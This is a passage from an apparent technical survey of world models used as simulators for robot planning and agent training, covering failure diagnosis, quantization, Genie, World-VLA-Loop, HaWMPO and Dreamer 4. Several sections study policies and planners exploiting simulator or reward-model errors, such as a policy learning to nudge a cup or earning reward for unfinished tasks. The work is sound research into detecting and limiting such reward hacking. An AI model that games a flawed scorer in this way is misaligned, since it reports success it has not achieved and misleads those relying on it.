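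The readout might have succeeded by recognizing the action rather than its predicted result. To check, the researchers removed everything they could predict from the model's representation of the action, and the imagined scene still had a correlation of 0.11 with the outcome. In the reverse test, the action's remaining correlation was only 0.02. Some of the useful information reached the part of the network that computes the value, where a readout had a correlation of 0.11, but it was lost in the final step, which turns this representation into a single number.

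Gao and colleagues attribute the loss to training the value head to predict eventual success. Success depends mostly on the situation, such as whether a hand is holding a cup or has dropped it. A value head can therefore predict success well without distinguishing between two slightly different ways of reaching for the same cup.

Other value models have compared actions more successfully. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent tried each of four sampled actions for one step in a copy of its environment, and a value model rated the resulting states. Choosing the action that led to the best-rated state raised the success rate to 70.4%, from 56.9% with majority vote. The ratings ordered pairs of actions correctly 71% of the time in the quarter of cases where they were furthest apart, but only 53% of the time in the half where they were closest.

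*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) used a model that rates robot actions directly, without predicting their outcomes. Average success was highest with 32 candidate actions, the largest number tested, but only slightly higher than with 8 or 16.

Even a perfect prediction of the next scene is sometimes not enough to predict the outcome. On a stove-lighting task, shifts of 2 cm led to consistent differences in success, but neither the imagined nor the real scene showed them 16 or 32 steps later. The differences arose later in the episode, beyond the model's horizon.

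### Leaving the policy only when it is likely to fail

Gao and colleagues first trained a ranker to choose among the displaced candidates, with a rule that it should keep the original movement unless another looked better by some margin. In validation, the best margin was so large that the ranker never changed anything. They therefore built a selector with a separate failure gate, which works as follows:

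1. At steps 0, 32 and 64 of an episode, Cosmos Policy proposes a movement and imagines its result.
2. The gate estimates from the model's internal representation how likely this movement is to fail. If the risk is below a threshold, the robot executes the movement unchanged.
3. Otherwise, the model imagines twelve displaced versions, one small and one large shift in each of six directions.
4. The ranker, trained on the real outcomes of such shifts, picks one for the robot to execute.

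*Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Evaluation* (Gao et al., 2026) describes an earlier method with a gate, called GeoBoN. It decides whether to draw extra samples, then picks the one whose imagined camera views fit together best geometrically. The newer gate instead learned from task outcomes to predict when the policy will fail.

Gao and colleagues trained the selector on 320 starting states from LIBERO-Plus and froze it before testing. On 400 new states, the selector raised success by 2.0 points per decision. With the same gate, a random shift lowered success by 1.9 points, and always using the shift that worked best in training changed success by 0.1 points. The gain therefore depended on matching the shift to the scene.

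Over full episodes, the selector raised the success rate from 76.9% to 81.6%. When the robot started in an unusual pose, the rate rose from 65.1% to 75.8%. When only the objects had moved, it fell slightly, from 88.6% to 87.4%. Across all 1,440 runs, the selector completed 127 that the policy alone failed, but failed 59 that the policy alone completed.

The researchers then retrained the selector without some of the tasks and tested it on those tasks, using only episodes with unusual starting poses. The success rate rose from 62.6% to 69.8%, with gains on 30 of the 40 tasks. A selector trained on all the tasks reached 76.0% on the same episodes, so about half of the gain remained when the selector had not been trained on the tested tasks. Only the selector was retrained without these tasks; the underlying robot model was the same in both cases.

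The imagined futures may have contributed less to these gains than the training on real outcomes. In validation on familiar tasks, the full selector gained 2.5 points per decision. A version whose ranker used only the current scene and the direction of the shift gained 1.9, a difference within the margin of error. The gate worked equally well when it used only the current scene. As with ForeCritic's predictions about machine-learning programs, a scorer trained on real results could provide most of the benefit without imagined outcomes.

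## When more search helps a visual planner and when it does not

Gao and colleagues' selector chose among at most 13 movements at a time, but some visual planners consider thousands of action sequences before they act. A larger search is more likely to include a good plan, but also a bad one that the simulator scores too highly. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether such planners fail because they don't find a good plan or because the simulator scores a bad one too highly.

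Most of the tests use DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, two simulators that predict image features instead of full video. A fixed network, DINOv2, turns the camera image into a grid of features, each a list of numbers describing one part of the image. A trained predictor then estimates the features that would follow a sequence of actions. The scorer measures the distance between the predicted features and those of a goal image, and adds a small term for the robot's own position. Lower scores are better.

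The planner searches for a plan with the cross-entropy method. In each round, it samples 300 action sequences, keeps the ten with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next 300 around their average. On the block-pushing tasks described below, it runs 30 rounds, or 9,000 candidates, and then executes the average of the last ten it kept.

### Search failures and scoring failures

In a search failure, the planner never tries a good action sequence that its cost function would have ranked first. In a scoring failure, the cost function assigns a bad sequence a lower cost than a good one, so trying the good one wouldn't help.

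To tell them apart, Jia and colleagues needed tasks with known solutions. They took short stretches of recorded demonstrations, replayed the actions, and used the final image as the goal. When the planner failed such a task, they scored the demonstrated actions with the planner's own cost. With $c$ for the cost, $\bar a$ for the known solution and $C$ for the candidates the planner tried, it is a search failure if

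$$c(\bar a) < \min_{a \in C} c(a),$$

and a scoring failure otherwise. Researchers in machine translation had earlier used a similar test.

The result depends on the solution and the candidates being compared. A search failure shows that the planner would have picked this solution if it had sampled it, but a larger search might still not find it. When there is a scoring failure, the search may also have missed other good plans. A scoring failure can come from either the simulator or the scorer. To separate the two, Jia and colleagues executed plans and applied the same cost to the image the robot actually reached.

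### Different failures in different tasks

In PushT, a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner with DINO-WM failed on 20 of 64 development tasks. In 17 of these, the known solution scored better on the planner's objective than all 900 candidates that Jia and colleagues recorded from three of the 30 search rounds. They executed the candidates and found that choosing perfectly among them would have solved only the other three tasks.

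On 96 official test tasks, 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM were search failures. In Wall, where a dot must pass through a door to reach its goal, 19 of 25 failures were also search failures. These are both simple two-dimensional tasks, and they account for nearly all of the study's search failures.

In Metaworld, a simulated robot arm opens doors, slides plates and presses buttons. The planner failed on 67 of 112 tasks with DINO-WM and on 85 with JEPA-WM, and every failure was a scoring failure. With DINO-WM, the cost had an AUROC of 0.94 when computed from real outcomes, meaning that a randomly chosen successful plan had a lower cost than a randomly chosen failed one 94% of the time. When the cost was computed from predicted outcomes, the AUROC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The scoring failures therefore came mostly from inaccurate predictions rather than from the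 cost function.

This result applies to goals that a 30-step plan can reach. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, tested a Metaworld task in which none of the planner's candidates reached the goal within the horizon. Choosing among those candidates by the cost of their real outcomes was only slightly better than choosing at random. Jia and colleagues also found no remedy for Metaworld's official tasks, whose goals lie 100 steps ahead.

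### A door that opens only in the simulator

In one Metaworld task, the robot has to open a door. Jia and colleagues used a decoder to turn the features DINO-WM predicted for the planner's best-scoring plan into an image. The image shows the door swung open with the robot's hand at its edge, but when the robot executed the plan, the door stopped about halfway.

The predicted cost of this plan was 0.79, but its real cost was 1.67. The known solution had a predicted cost of 1.00 and a real cost of zero. The simulator underestimated the bad plan's cost by 0.88 and overestimated the known solution's cost by 1.00. These errors total 1.88, which is more than the real difference of 1.67, so the bad plan ranked first. They are the two errors in the earlier regret bound, one on the chosen candidate and one on the best.

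Across the Metaworld tasks with DINO-WM, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost failed 68 times. In every failure, its real cost was higher than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3.

### Four times as many candidates

Jia and colleagues then increased the search from 300 to 1,200 sequences per round. Before measuring the real costs of the larger search, they forecast that reductions in predicted cost would carry over to real cost on PushT but not on Metaworld. The table gives the rank correlation between the changes in the two costs across tasks.

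| Tasks | Simulator | Solved, normal search | Solved, larger search | Tasks where real cost fell | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96) | DINO-WM | 62 | 70 | 56 | 0.51 |
| PushT (96) | JEPA-WM | 68 | 70 | 53 | 0.24 |
| Metaworld (112) | DINO-WM | 45 | 43 | 48 | -0.10 |
| Metaworld (112) | JEPA-WM | 27 | 34 | 53 | -0.02 |

On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks with each simulator, but it lowered the real cost on fewer than half. The optimizer's curse explains some gap between the two costs, but here a lower predicted cost did not indicate a better result. JEPA-WM's seven extra successes could be due to chance. The contrast between PushT and Metaworld is statistically clear for DINO-WM but not for JEPA-WM.

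Searching less didn't solve the problem either. On 28 Metaworld development tasks with DINO-WM, cutting the search from 300 to 30 sequences per round reduced the number of solved tasks from 13 to 9. All failures were still scoring failures, because in each failed task even 450 candidates included one whose predicted cost was no higher than the known solution's.

How the planner samples candidates can matter as much as how many it tries. DINO-WM takes actions in blocks of five, but its standard planner samples the five independently, so they partly cancel out. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) sampled one action per block and used it for all five steps. With the same three simulators, planning objectives and search budgets, failures on PushT, Wall and a maze task fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. Better search could therefore prevent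 at least 55% of the original failures.

The same change reduced successes on PushT from 52 to 34 out of 96 when the planner executed the single candidate with the lowest predicted cost instead of an average. On 24 of these tasks, Yin and colleagues found that 35% of the planned movements were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for the averaging planner. The median real cost was also four times the predicted one. A planner can thus exploit errors in the simulator even on tasks where most failures come from too little search.

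### More choices from a fixed set

A larger run of the cross-entropy method changes the kinds of plans sampled as well as their number. Jia and colleagues varied only the number of candidates by using the simulator to choose from random subsets of action sequences they had already executed. On PushT, success rose from 35% with one candidate to 69% with 900. A successful candidate was available in 73% of tasks, so the simulator picked one in nearly every task where it could.

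For Metaworld, the candidates were 30 demonstration segments per task. DINO-WM's success rate was 45% with one candidate, 54% with five and 50% with all 30. At least one of the 30 candidates succeeded in 95% of tasks, and choosing the one with the lowest real cost succeeded in 80%.

The average combined opposite trends. In the third of tasks where DINO-WM ranked the candidates best, increasing their number from one to 30 raised success from 47% to 63%. In the third where it ranked them worst, success fell from 42% to 32%. Part of this pattern results from the sorting, because Jia and colleagues grouped the tasks using the same candidates and outcomes. Still, it shows that adding candidates can lower success on some tasks while the overall rate barely changes.

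### Lowering the simulator's precision

PushT and Metaworld differ in many ways, so the tasks themselves could explain the different failures. To test this, Jia and colleagues kept PushT's tasks, planner, image encoder and cost function unchanged and made only the predictor worse. They rounded the predictor's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to 6, 5, 4 or 3 bits. A 4-bit weight can take at most 16 values. The table gives results for 96 new PushT tasks.

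| Simulator | Precision of the predictor | Solved | Search failures | Scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Full | 55 | 29 | 12 |
| DINO-WM | 6 bits | 34 | 25 | 37 |
| DINO-WM | 5 bits | 24 | 19 | 53 |
| DINO-WM | 4 bits | 8 | 6 | 82 |
| JEPA-WM | Full | 57 | 35 | 4 |
| JEPA-WM | 6 bits | 59 | 32 | 5 |
| JEPA-WM | 5 bits | 52 | 35 | 9 |
| JEPA-WM | 4 bits | 33 | 22 | 41 |

With 3-bit predictors, the planner solved none of 32 development tasks, and every failure was a scoring failure.

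Lowering the precision alone made scoring failures the majority for both simulators. With DINO-WM, reducing it to 4 bits led to 70 more scoring failures, 23 fewer search failures and 47 fewer successes. So lower precision made many plans fail that would otherwise have worked, and changed why other plans failed.

This is strong evidence that a simulator's quality affects how a planner fails. A good simulator usually scores a solution above other plans, so trying more candidates helps. With a poor simulator, the planner may find the solution and still reject it. The counts don't show how many scoring failures involved exploitation, though, because the simulator may have underrated the known solution instead of overrating the chosen plan. *An Empirical Study of World Model Quantization* (2026) also found that very low precision weakened the link between DINO-WM's planning cost and task success,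 and that further optimization couldn't fix the resulting failures.

### Why precision is not the same as size

The 4-bit version of DINO-WM has as many parameters as the original, but rounding its weights damaged the network after it had learned. A smaller network would have fewer parameters to learn with from the start. The 4-bit version's failures therefore don't show how a smaller simulator would fail, or whether a planner would exploit a larger one less.

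*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) proposed that training a language model at lower precision has an effect similar to reducing its number of parameters. But Jia and colleagues rounded the weights after training, and Kumar and colleagues found that this kind of rounding does more damage to models trained on more data.

The number of bits doesn't correspond to a fixed level of quality either. *Where Bits Matter in World Model Planning* (2026) found that DINO-WM performed about as well at 6 bits as at 16 on Wall, but Jia and colleagues' 6-bit version lost over a third of its successes on PushT. *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026) restored 4-bit simulators to nearly their original planning performance by calibrating them after rounding. It also found that planning success depended not only on the average squared prediction error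 but also on where the errors occurred and how they were distributed.

Rounding errors may be especially easy for a planner to exploit because they repeat each time the simulator evaluates the same action sequence. Averaging repeated rollouts wouldn't remove them. *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* (2026) examines this problem in DINO-WM and another planner.

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested the effect of size by making a predictor 81 times larger. Its predictions improved, but it couldn't reliably rank actions for goals any further ahead than the smaller one could. That limit depended mainly on the length of the rollout. They didn't measure whether the planner exploited the larger predictor's errors less.

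### V-JEPA-2-AC in a simulated kitchen

Jia and colleagues also tested V-JEPA-2-AC, a simulator with one billion parameters trained on recordings of real robots. It too uses the cross-entropy method to find actions whose predicted features are close to those of a goal image, as *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes. The tests used 90 short reaching and picking tasks in RoboCasa, the simulated kitchen.

V-JEPA-2-AC solved 80 tasks, and a version of DINO-WM trained on the same robot data solved 75. All 25 failures were scoring failures. On separate development tasks, the cost function ranked real outcomes well, with an AUROC of 0.97 for V-JEPA-2-AC and 0.89 for DINO-WM. On predicted outcomes, the AUROC was only 0.38 and 0.55, respectively. V-JEPA-2-AC's figures come from only eight tasks.

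The larger simulator failed slightly less often, but in the same way. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two models also use different image encoders. The tasks were easy, too, since leaving the arm motionless solved 69 of the 90. Training the predictors further on other demonstrations from the kitchen raised success to 84 for V-JEPA-2-AC and 82 for DINO-WM. Relevant training data therefore helped DINO-WM at least as much as switching to the larger simulator would have.

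### Averaging demonstrations without a simulator

A robot may do better without a simulator that ranks plans badly. Jia and colleagues' alternative finds the 30 demonstration segments whose starting and final hand positions best match the robot's current position and goal. It then averages their actions at each step and executes the result. The table shows how many of 168 new Metaworld tasks each method solved.

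| Method | DINO-WM | JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses one of the 30 | 84 | 87 |
| Search starts from the 30 | 92 | 89 |
| Nearest demonstration, no simulator | 93 | 93 |
| Average of the 30, no simulator | 127 | 127 |
| Best of the 30 by real cost | 134 | 135 |

The method in the last row requires executing all 30 candidates, so it isn't usable as a planner. It shows that the same cost function could identify good demonstrations when applied to real outcomes.

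Averaging helps when the demonstrations miss the solution in different directions. Suppose each one misses by a shared offset $b$ plus an independent random deviation with variance $s^2$. A randomly chosen demonstration has an average squared error of $b^2+s^2$. Averaging $K$ demonstrations reduces this to $b^2+s^2/K$ but does not remove the shared offset. A planner with an accurate simulator could do better by picking a demonstration whose deviation cancels that offset.

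This simple model fails when the path has to be precise. On Wall, averaging the demonstrations solved only 3 of 64 tasks because they went through the door at different times, while starting the search from demonstrations solved 59.

The precision experiment shows the trade-off on a fixed set of 96 new PushT tasks. Averaging didn't use the simulator, so it solved 53 tasks at every precision. Starting DINO-WM's search from demonstrations solved 86 at full precision, 57 at 6 bits, 44 at 5 bits and 6 at 4 bits. The differences between the two methods at 6 and 5 bits could be chance, so the precision at which averaging becomes better is uncertain.

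Averaging also needs many demonstrations and the hand's goal position. Without that position, it solved only 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks. Most of its advantage over searching from demonstrations came from placing the hand correctly, and its advantage in placing the object could be due to chance. However, averaging also placed the object correctly more often than letting the simulator choose among the same 30 demonstrations. It did so in 138 tasks, compared with 108 for DINO-WM and 107 for JEPA-WM. In RoboCasa, averaging solved 88 of 90 tasks, but copying the nearest demonstration did too.

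Choosing between these methods doesn't require finding out why the planner fails. In every setting that Jia and colleagues tested, comparing the success rates of the ordinary search and averaging led to the same choice as diagnosing the failure. They ran both averaging and the search from demonstrations without replanning, so the robot could not correct a plan after seeing its first results.

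## Genie and agents trained inside generated worlds

The planners described so far query a simulator each time they choose an action. An agent can instead practise in a simulator beforehand and then act without it, as Ha and Schmidhuber's game-playing controller did. Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds from a picture or a written description, so an agent can practise in scenes that nobody programmed.

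Like UniSim, Genie generates new frames from past frames and the user's action. With $x_t$ for the frame at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action, it samples

$$x_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\;a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

The model adds the new frame to the history and repeats the process. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that this is harder than generating a whole video at once because inaccuracies accumulate. Genie 3 has no explicit 3D model of the scene, so it has to use earlier frames to recover a tree that has left the view.

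### Learning controls from unlabelled video

Training such a model normally requires recordings of the player's actions, which most internet video lacks. Wu and colleagues cite the first Genie, from 2024, to show that a model can learn interactive environments without them. It trained on about 30,000 hours of footage from two-dimensional platform games and inferred the actions itself.

One network looks at the frames so far and the next frame, and has to summarize the change as one of eight codes. A second network gets the earlier frames and the code, and tries to reconstruct the next frame:

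$$z_t = q(x_1,\dots,x_{t+1}), \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = g(x_1,\dots,x_t,\,z_t), \qquad z_t \in \{1,\dots,8\}.$$

Training reduces the difference between the predicted next frame $\hat x_{t+1}$ and the actual one $x_{t+1}$. One of eight codes can't describe a whole picture, so the code is most useful when it carries what the earlier frames don't show. In a platform game, that is mostly the player's move. During play there is no next frame to inspect, so the user picks the code and the model generates the frame. The codes, called latent actions, aren't labeled, so the user has to try them to learn which one makes the character jump.

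An agent also needs to know which real button each code corresponds to. Genie's developers used the codes to label videos of expert play in CoinRun, another platform game, and trained a policy to imitate the experts. About 200 examples with known buttons were enough for this policy to match one trained on the true actions. The codes therefore contained information about control, but this agent did not practise inside generated frames.

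### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

Later versions of Genie accept ordinary controls. Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a source of unlimited new worlds for training and testing agents. But it often began to hallucinate well before its 60-second limit, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds*.

| Version | Announced | Resolution | Length of interaction | Control |
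|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 360p | up to a minute, often less | keyboard and mouse |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 720p | a few minutes | navigation, plus text to trigger events |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | 720p | about a minute | keyboard, plus live text |

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the newest version of Genie on October 27. Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Developers got access through the Gemini API a day later (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026).

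Genie 4 supports shorter sessions than Genie 3 did, but it improves realism, sound, the movement of people, and the user's ability to change the scene by typing. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the video generator Gemini Omni keeps the world's appearance and behaviour realistic, and other Gemini models help keep the world coherent through reasoning. The launch announcement, quoted in Deutscher's *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (2026), describes Gemini as breaking goals into steps and reviewing the frames to "verify that each step succeeded". If the user intervenes, Gemini changes its plan.

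Google DeepMind also lists the model's flaws. Objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves. The model still has difficulty simulating interactions among several independent agents, as did the language models that simulated Diplomacy. Its versions of real places are not fully accurate, and written text is often illegible unless the initial description includes it.

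An agent in training could learn to earn reward from drifting objects, which a viewer would see only as a visual flaw. For example, an agent that earns a point for finding a key might learn to keep turning around until the model generates one.

### What agents have done in these worlds

Parker-Holder and Fruchter placed a recent version of SIMA, an agent for 3D virtual settings, in worlds generated by Genie 3 and gave it a set of goals in each. SIMA sent navigation commands, and Genie 3 generated what happened in response without being given the goal. Parker-Holder and Fruchter present this as a compatibility test and give no success rate.

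In November 2025, Google DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent that uses a Gemini model to reason about its goals. It could navigate and follow instructions in new worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 can also learn from its own attempts, with Gemini setting the tasks and estimating the rewards. DeepMind tried this in generated worlds too. There, both the simulator and the scorer are learned models, so the agent could gain rewards by exploiting errors in either.

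Google DeepMind mentions SIMA only as a future use of Genie 4. The one agent experiment it describes with Genie 4 is a robotics demonstration in which Gemini 4 Argon, a large language model, writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders the scene. DeepMind reports no measured result for the demonstration.

Captions are a poor substitute for motor commands for testing whether a plan works, because a caption such as "the arm dispenses liquid into the plate" already states the outcome. If the video shows the liquid landing in the plate, that is evidence that Genie 4 followed the caption, but little evidence that a real arm would have succeeded. Gemini's supervision could add to the problem. Genie 3 simulated SIMA's actions without being given SIMA's goal, whereas Gemini helps Genie 4 make the requested steps happen. This help is useful for making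 films, but a planner needs a simulator in which bad plans fail.

The published uses of Genie are training, testing and demonstration. Google DeepMind has not described any system in which Genie scores candidate actions so that an agent can execute the best one elsewhere. Genie is therefore relevant here as a place where agents practise, and the evidence on what goes wrong during such practice comes from other simulators.

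### Many updates instead of one choice

When an agent in training picks an overrated action, it becomes more likely to propose that action again. An agent that uses best-of-N can pick an overrated action only if one is among its N candidates, and the choice doesn't change its policy.

Suppose a robot tries to grasp a cup properly in 99% of its attempts, and this works 60% of the time in both the simulator and reality. In the other 1% it nudges the cup, which works 70% of the time in the simulator but only 10% of the time in reality. If the robot compares eight attempts sampled from this policy before each action, at least one will be a nudge in about 8% of decisions, so the robot can choose the nudge in at most about 8% of them.

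Now let the robot train instead. Each update multiplies the probability of an action by $e^{0.5\,\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is its predicted success rate, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After $K$ updates, the odds of a nudge are

$$\frac{1}{99}\,e^{0.05K}.$$

After 92 updates, the robot is about equally likely to nudge the cup or grasp it. After 200, it nudges the cup 99.6% of the time. Its predicted success has risen from 60% to 70%, while its real success has fallen from nearly 60% to 10%. Replanning on the real table doesn't help much, because when the cup hasn't moved, the policy nudges it again.

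A real training run is noisier than this. As the policy changes, it also reaches situations that the simulator's training data cover less well, so new errors can appear that were irrelevant at the start. Something similar happened when an overrated NanoChat change spread to 79% of a research agent's proposals.

A common safeguard subtracts a penalty for departing from the original policy $\pi_0$. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the best policy weights each action by $\pi_0(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\beta}$, the same form as CURE's planner. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share of nudges settles at 2.7% however long training lasts.

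### World-VLA-Loop: retraining the simulator

The robot policies in the next two cases are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that video simulators often show a successful grasp when the robot has narrowly missed the object. This is another example of the optimism bias in robot video, and it is a problem for training because a policy that is still learning produces many near misses.

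Their first remedy was to train a simulator, based on the video model Cosmos-Predict 2, on 35,000 sequences from a physics engine, including failures that came close to succeeding. For each new task, they added about 50 successes and 50 near misses. They also trained the simulator to predict the reward from the internal representation it uses to generate frames.

In tests on 50 attempts at each of eight tasks, the generated video showed the right outcome 88.5% of the time on average, and the predicted reward was right 87.25% of the time. For pushing a cube with a real robot, the reward was wrong in 22% of attempts. A policy that trains on this reward will drift towards actions that are wrongly rewarded. The reward is also not an independent check on the frames, because the two share a representation.

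The second remedy addresses that drift:

1. The policy practises in the simulator, which generates the frames and the rewards.
2. The researchers run the updated policy in its real target environment and record its successes and near misses.
3. They add these recordings to the training data and retrain the simulator.
4. The policy practises again in the updated simulator.

On two tasks with a real robot, the first round raised the success rate by 23.4 points on one and 13.3 on the other. A second round added 13.3 points on average, though some of that gain may come simply from more practice. The policy can exploit the simulator's failure to distinguish a missed grasp from a successful one, and any resulting reward error.

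World-VLA-Loop records what its current policy does in real runs, whether or not the simulator rated that behaviour highly, whereas LM2LM tested the proposals with the highest predicted gains. As the policy comes to favour movements that the simulator overrates, though, its recordings will contain more of them, so both methods should increasingly expose the errors that matter most.

### HaWMPO: discounting hallucinated success

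*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulator fixed and tries to give less reward for its unreliable predictions. It starts from a policy trained on one expert demonstration per task. The simulator, adapted from the video generator Wan2.2, takes five frames and eight robot actions and generates the next eight frames. A separate reward model assesses whether these frames show progress towards the task, and another network estimates how hallucinated they are.

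To train this last network, they had the simulator predict recorded attempts and compared each prediction with the real footage. The hallucination score averages four measures: similarity of image features, depth, motion and image quality. During practice there is no real footage to compare with, so the network estimates the score $H$ from the generated frames, the actions and earlier images. The reward $R$ then becomes

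$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The training method compares each rollout with the others in its group. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes actions with positive advantages more likely.

In a group with one real success, one completely hallucinated success ($H=1$) and two failures, both successes have an advantage of 0.87 if there is no penalty. With $\alpha=0.3$, the real success gets 1.14 and the hallucinated one 0.54, so training still encourages the hallucinated success, but less strongly. With $\alpha=1$, the hallucinated success gets −0.5 and training discourages it.

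If every rollout in a group is equally hallucinated, the penalty scales all the rewards by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor out. The penalty can therefore steer the policy only between rollouts that differ in $H$. It also does nothing for an action that works in reality but fails in the simulator, since a reward of zero stays zero.

Chen and colleagues trained each policy for 200 steps and tested it on three groups of tasks from LIBERO. The table gives success rates in percent, and the last column uses $\alpha=0.3$.

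| Tasks | Before practice | Practice without the penalty | Practice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Object | 36.3 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| Average | 48.7 | 60.9 | 63.7 |

Practising in the flawed simulator produced most of the improvement, even without the penalty. The penalty added 2.8 points on average, nearly all from the Spatial tasks, and made results on the Goal tasks slightly worse. With $\alpha=1$, the Goal figure rose to 66.2. The paper is inconsistent about whether $\alpha$ was tuned for each group, but the averages above match a fixed value of 0.3. On a real humanoid robot, the policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials before practice, 29 after practice without the penalty and 32 after practice with it. That is too few trials to distinguish the last two results.

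The evidence that the policy exploited errors in the simulator is indirect. On the Object tasks, practice without the penalty raised success to 54.2% after 120 steps, but success then fell to 49.6%. With the penalty, it stayed between 52% and 53%. We would expect this pattern if the policy found more errors with longer training, but differences of this size could also be noise. Comparing imagined and real success at each stage would test this more directly.

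The hallucination detector did well on a small test. People labelled 50 short clips, and the detector ranked a hallucinated clip above a sound one 94% of the time. Ranking by image quality alone scored 31%, worse than guessing, so the hallucinated clips in this sample tended to look better than the sound ones. Image quality still makes up a quarter of the score that the detector learns to predict. These results suggest that more polished video from a larger generator would not make false successes easier to detect.

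### A scorer that rewards unfinished work

A policy can also learn the wrong thing in a world that behaves correctly. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm on Assemble-Nut, a MetaWorld benchmark task. An ordinary physics engine simulated the world, and only the reward was learned. It came from a vision-language model that judged from the images and the task instruction whether the robot had succeeded.

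The model often scored the task as complete too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut. In all five training runs, the reward rose but the robot never completed the task. The policy had exploited the model's scoring errors, so replacing the physics engine with a perfect video simulator would not have helped.

Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training starts. It takes three to ten expert demonstrations and cuts each one off at every possible moment, which gives many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second vision-language model looks at the scorer's mistakes on these clips and suggests a better instruction. The method keeps the new version if it improves

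$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the scorer rejects and TPR the share of finished ones that it accepts. False rewards therefore count far more than missed ones.

The search can exploit this weighting too. An instruction that rejects 98% of unfinished clips and accepts 90% of finished ones scores 0.989. One that leads the scorer to reject everything scores 1, but a policy can learn nothing from it. The search did find such instructions, and seldom moved away from them afterward. The researchers therefore repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result.

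Policies learned better with the new instructions than with the other vision-language scorers tested, both in simulation and on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. The remaining risk is that the clips all show an expert on the way to success. A policy in training can reach positions that no expert would pass through, and the scorer was never trained to reject those.

### Dreamer 4: practice that stays close to the recordings

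Dreamer 4, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the most impressive success of training an agent in a generated world. It learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game. Obtaining a diamond requires making a long sequence of tools and takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which the agent must choose using only the screen image.

The researchers first trained a video simulator on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including the players' inputs. They then trained a policy to imitate the players, together with a model that predicts the reward for tasks such as mining a block. Finally, the policy practised in the simulator, which stayed fixed. In the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. A policy trained only by imitation did worse.

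Those success rates were measured in Minecraft itself, so exploiting the simulator can't have inflated them. Several features of the training probably limited exploitation. The simulator had to learn only one game, from recordings of people doing what the agent was supposed to learn, so its training data covered the relevant situations far better than Genie's can cover an arbitrary scene. Imagined rollouts started from recorded situations. Each update used only whether a rollout went better or worse than expected, not by how much, so a wildly overrated rollout counted no more than a mildly overrated one.

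That last feature wouldn't have helped the robot that nudges its cup, because a small error that is always in the same direction still determines what the agent learns in the end. To limit that kind of error, Dreamer 4 penalized the agent for departing from the imitation policy, with a penalty similar to the one worked out above. The agent could become better and faster at things people do in Minecraft, but it had little chance of discovering a good method that none of the recorded players had used.

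## Short horizons, replanning and real execution

A simulator that predicts several steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. Suppose it predicts each step correctly 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the predicted state is still right with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ after five steps and $0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$ after thirty. An agent can limit these errors by simulating only a few steps ahead, observing the real state after each action, and executing only part of a plan before replanning.

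The last two are usually combined as replanning, which doesn't make the simulator more accurate. Over thirty real steps, an agent that replans every time still relies on 1.5 wrong one-step predictions on average and has a 79% chance of relying on at least one. But each wrong prediction lasts only until the next observation, so the agent can recover if its action was reversible.

### Short rollouts from real states

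Janner, Fu and colleagues' *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) is the usual source for keeping rollouts short. Their agent trained partly on imagined experience. It imagined a few steps from states it had really visited, rather than whole episodes from the start. They call these short sequences branched rollouts and trace the idea to Dyna, a 1990 method that imagined a single step.

For full rollouts, the bound on the gap between imagined and real reward grows with the square of the horizon. For branched rollouts, the part of the bound caused by simulator error grows only in proportion to the number of imagined steps. Taken literally, the first version of the branched-rollout bound implied that the simulator should not be used at all. Imagined steps became worthwhile in theory only after the bound included a measurement of how well the simulator generalized to new policies.

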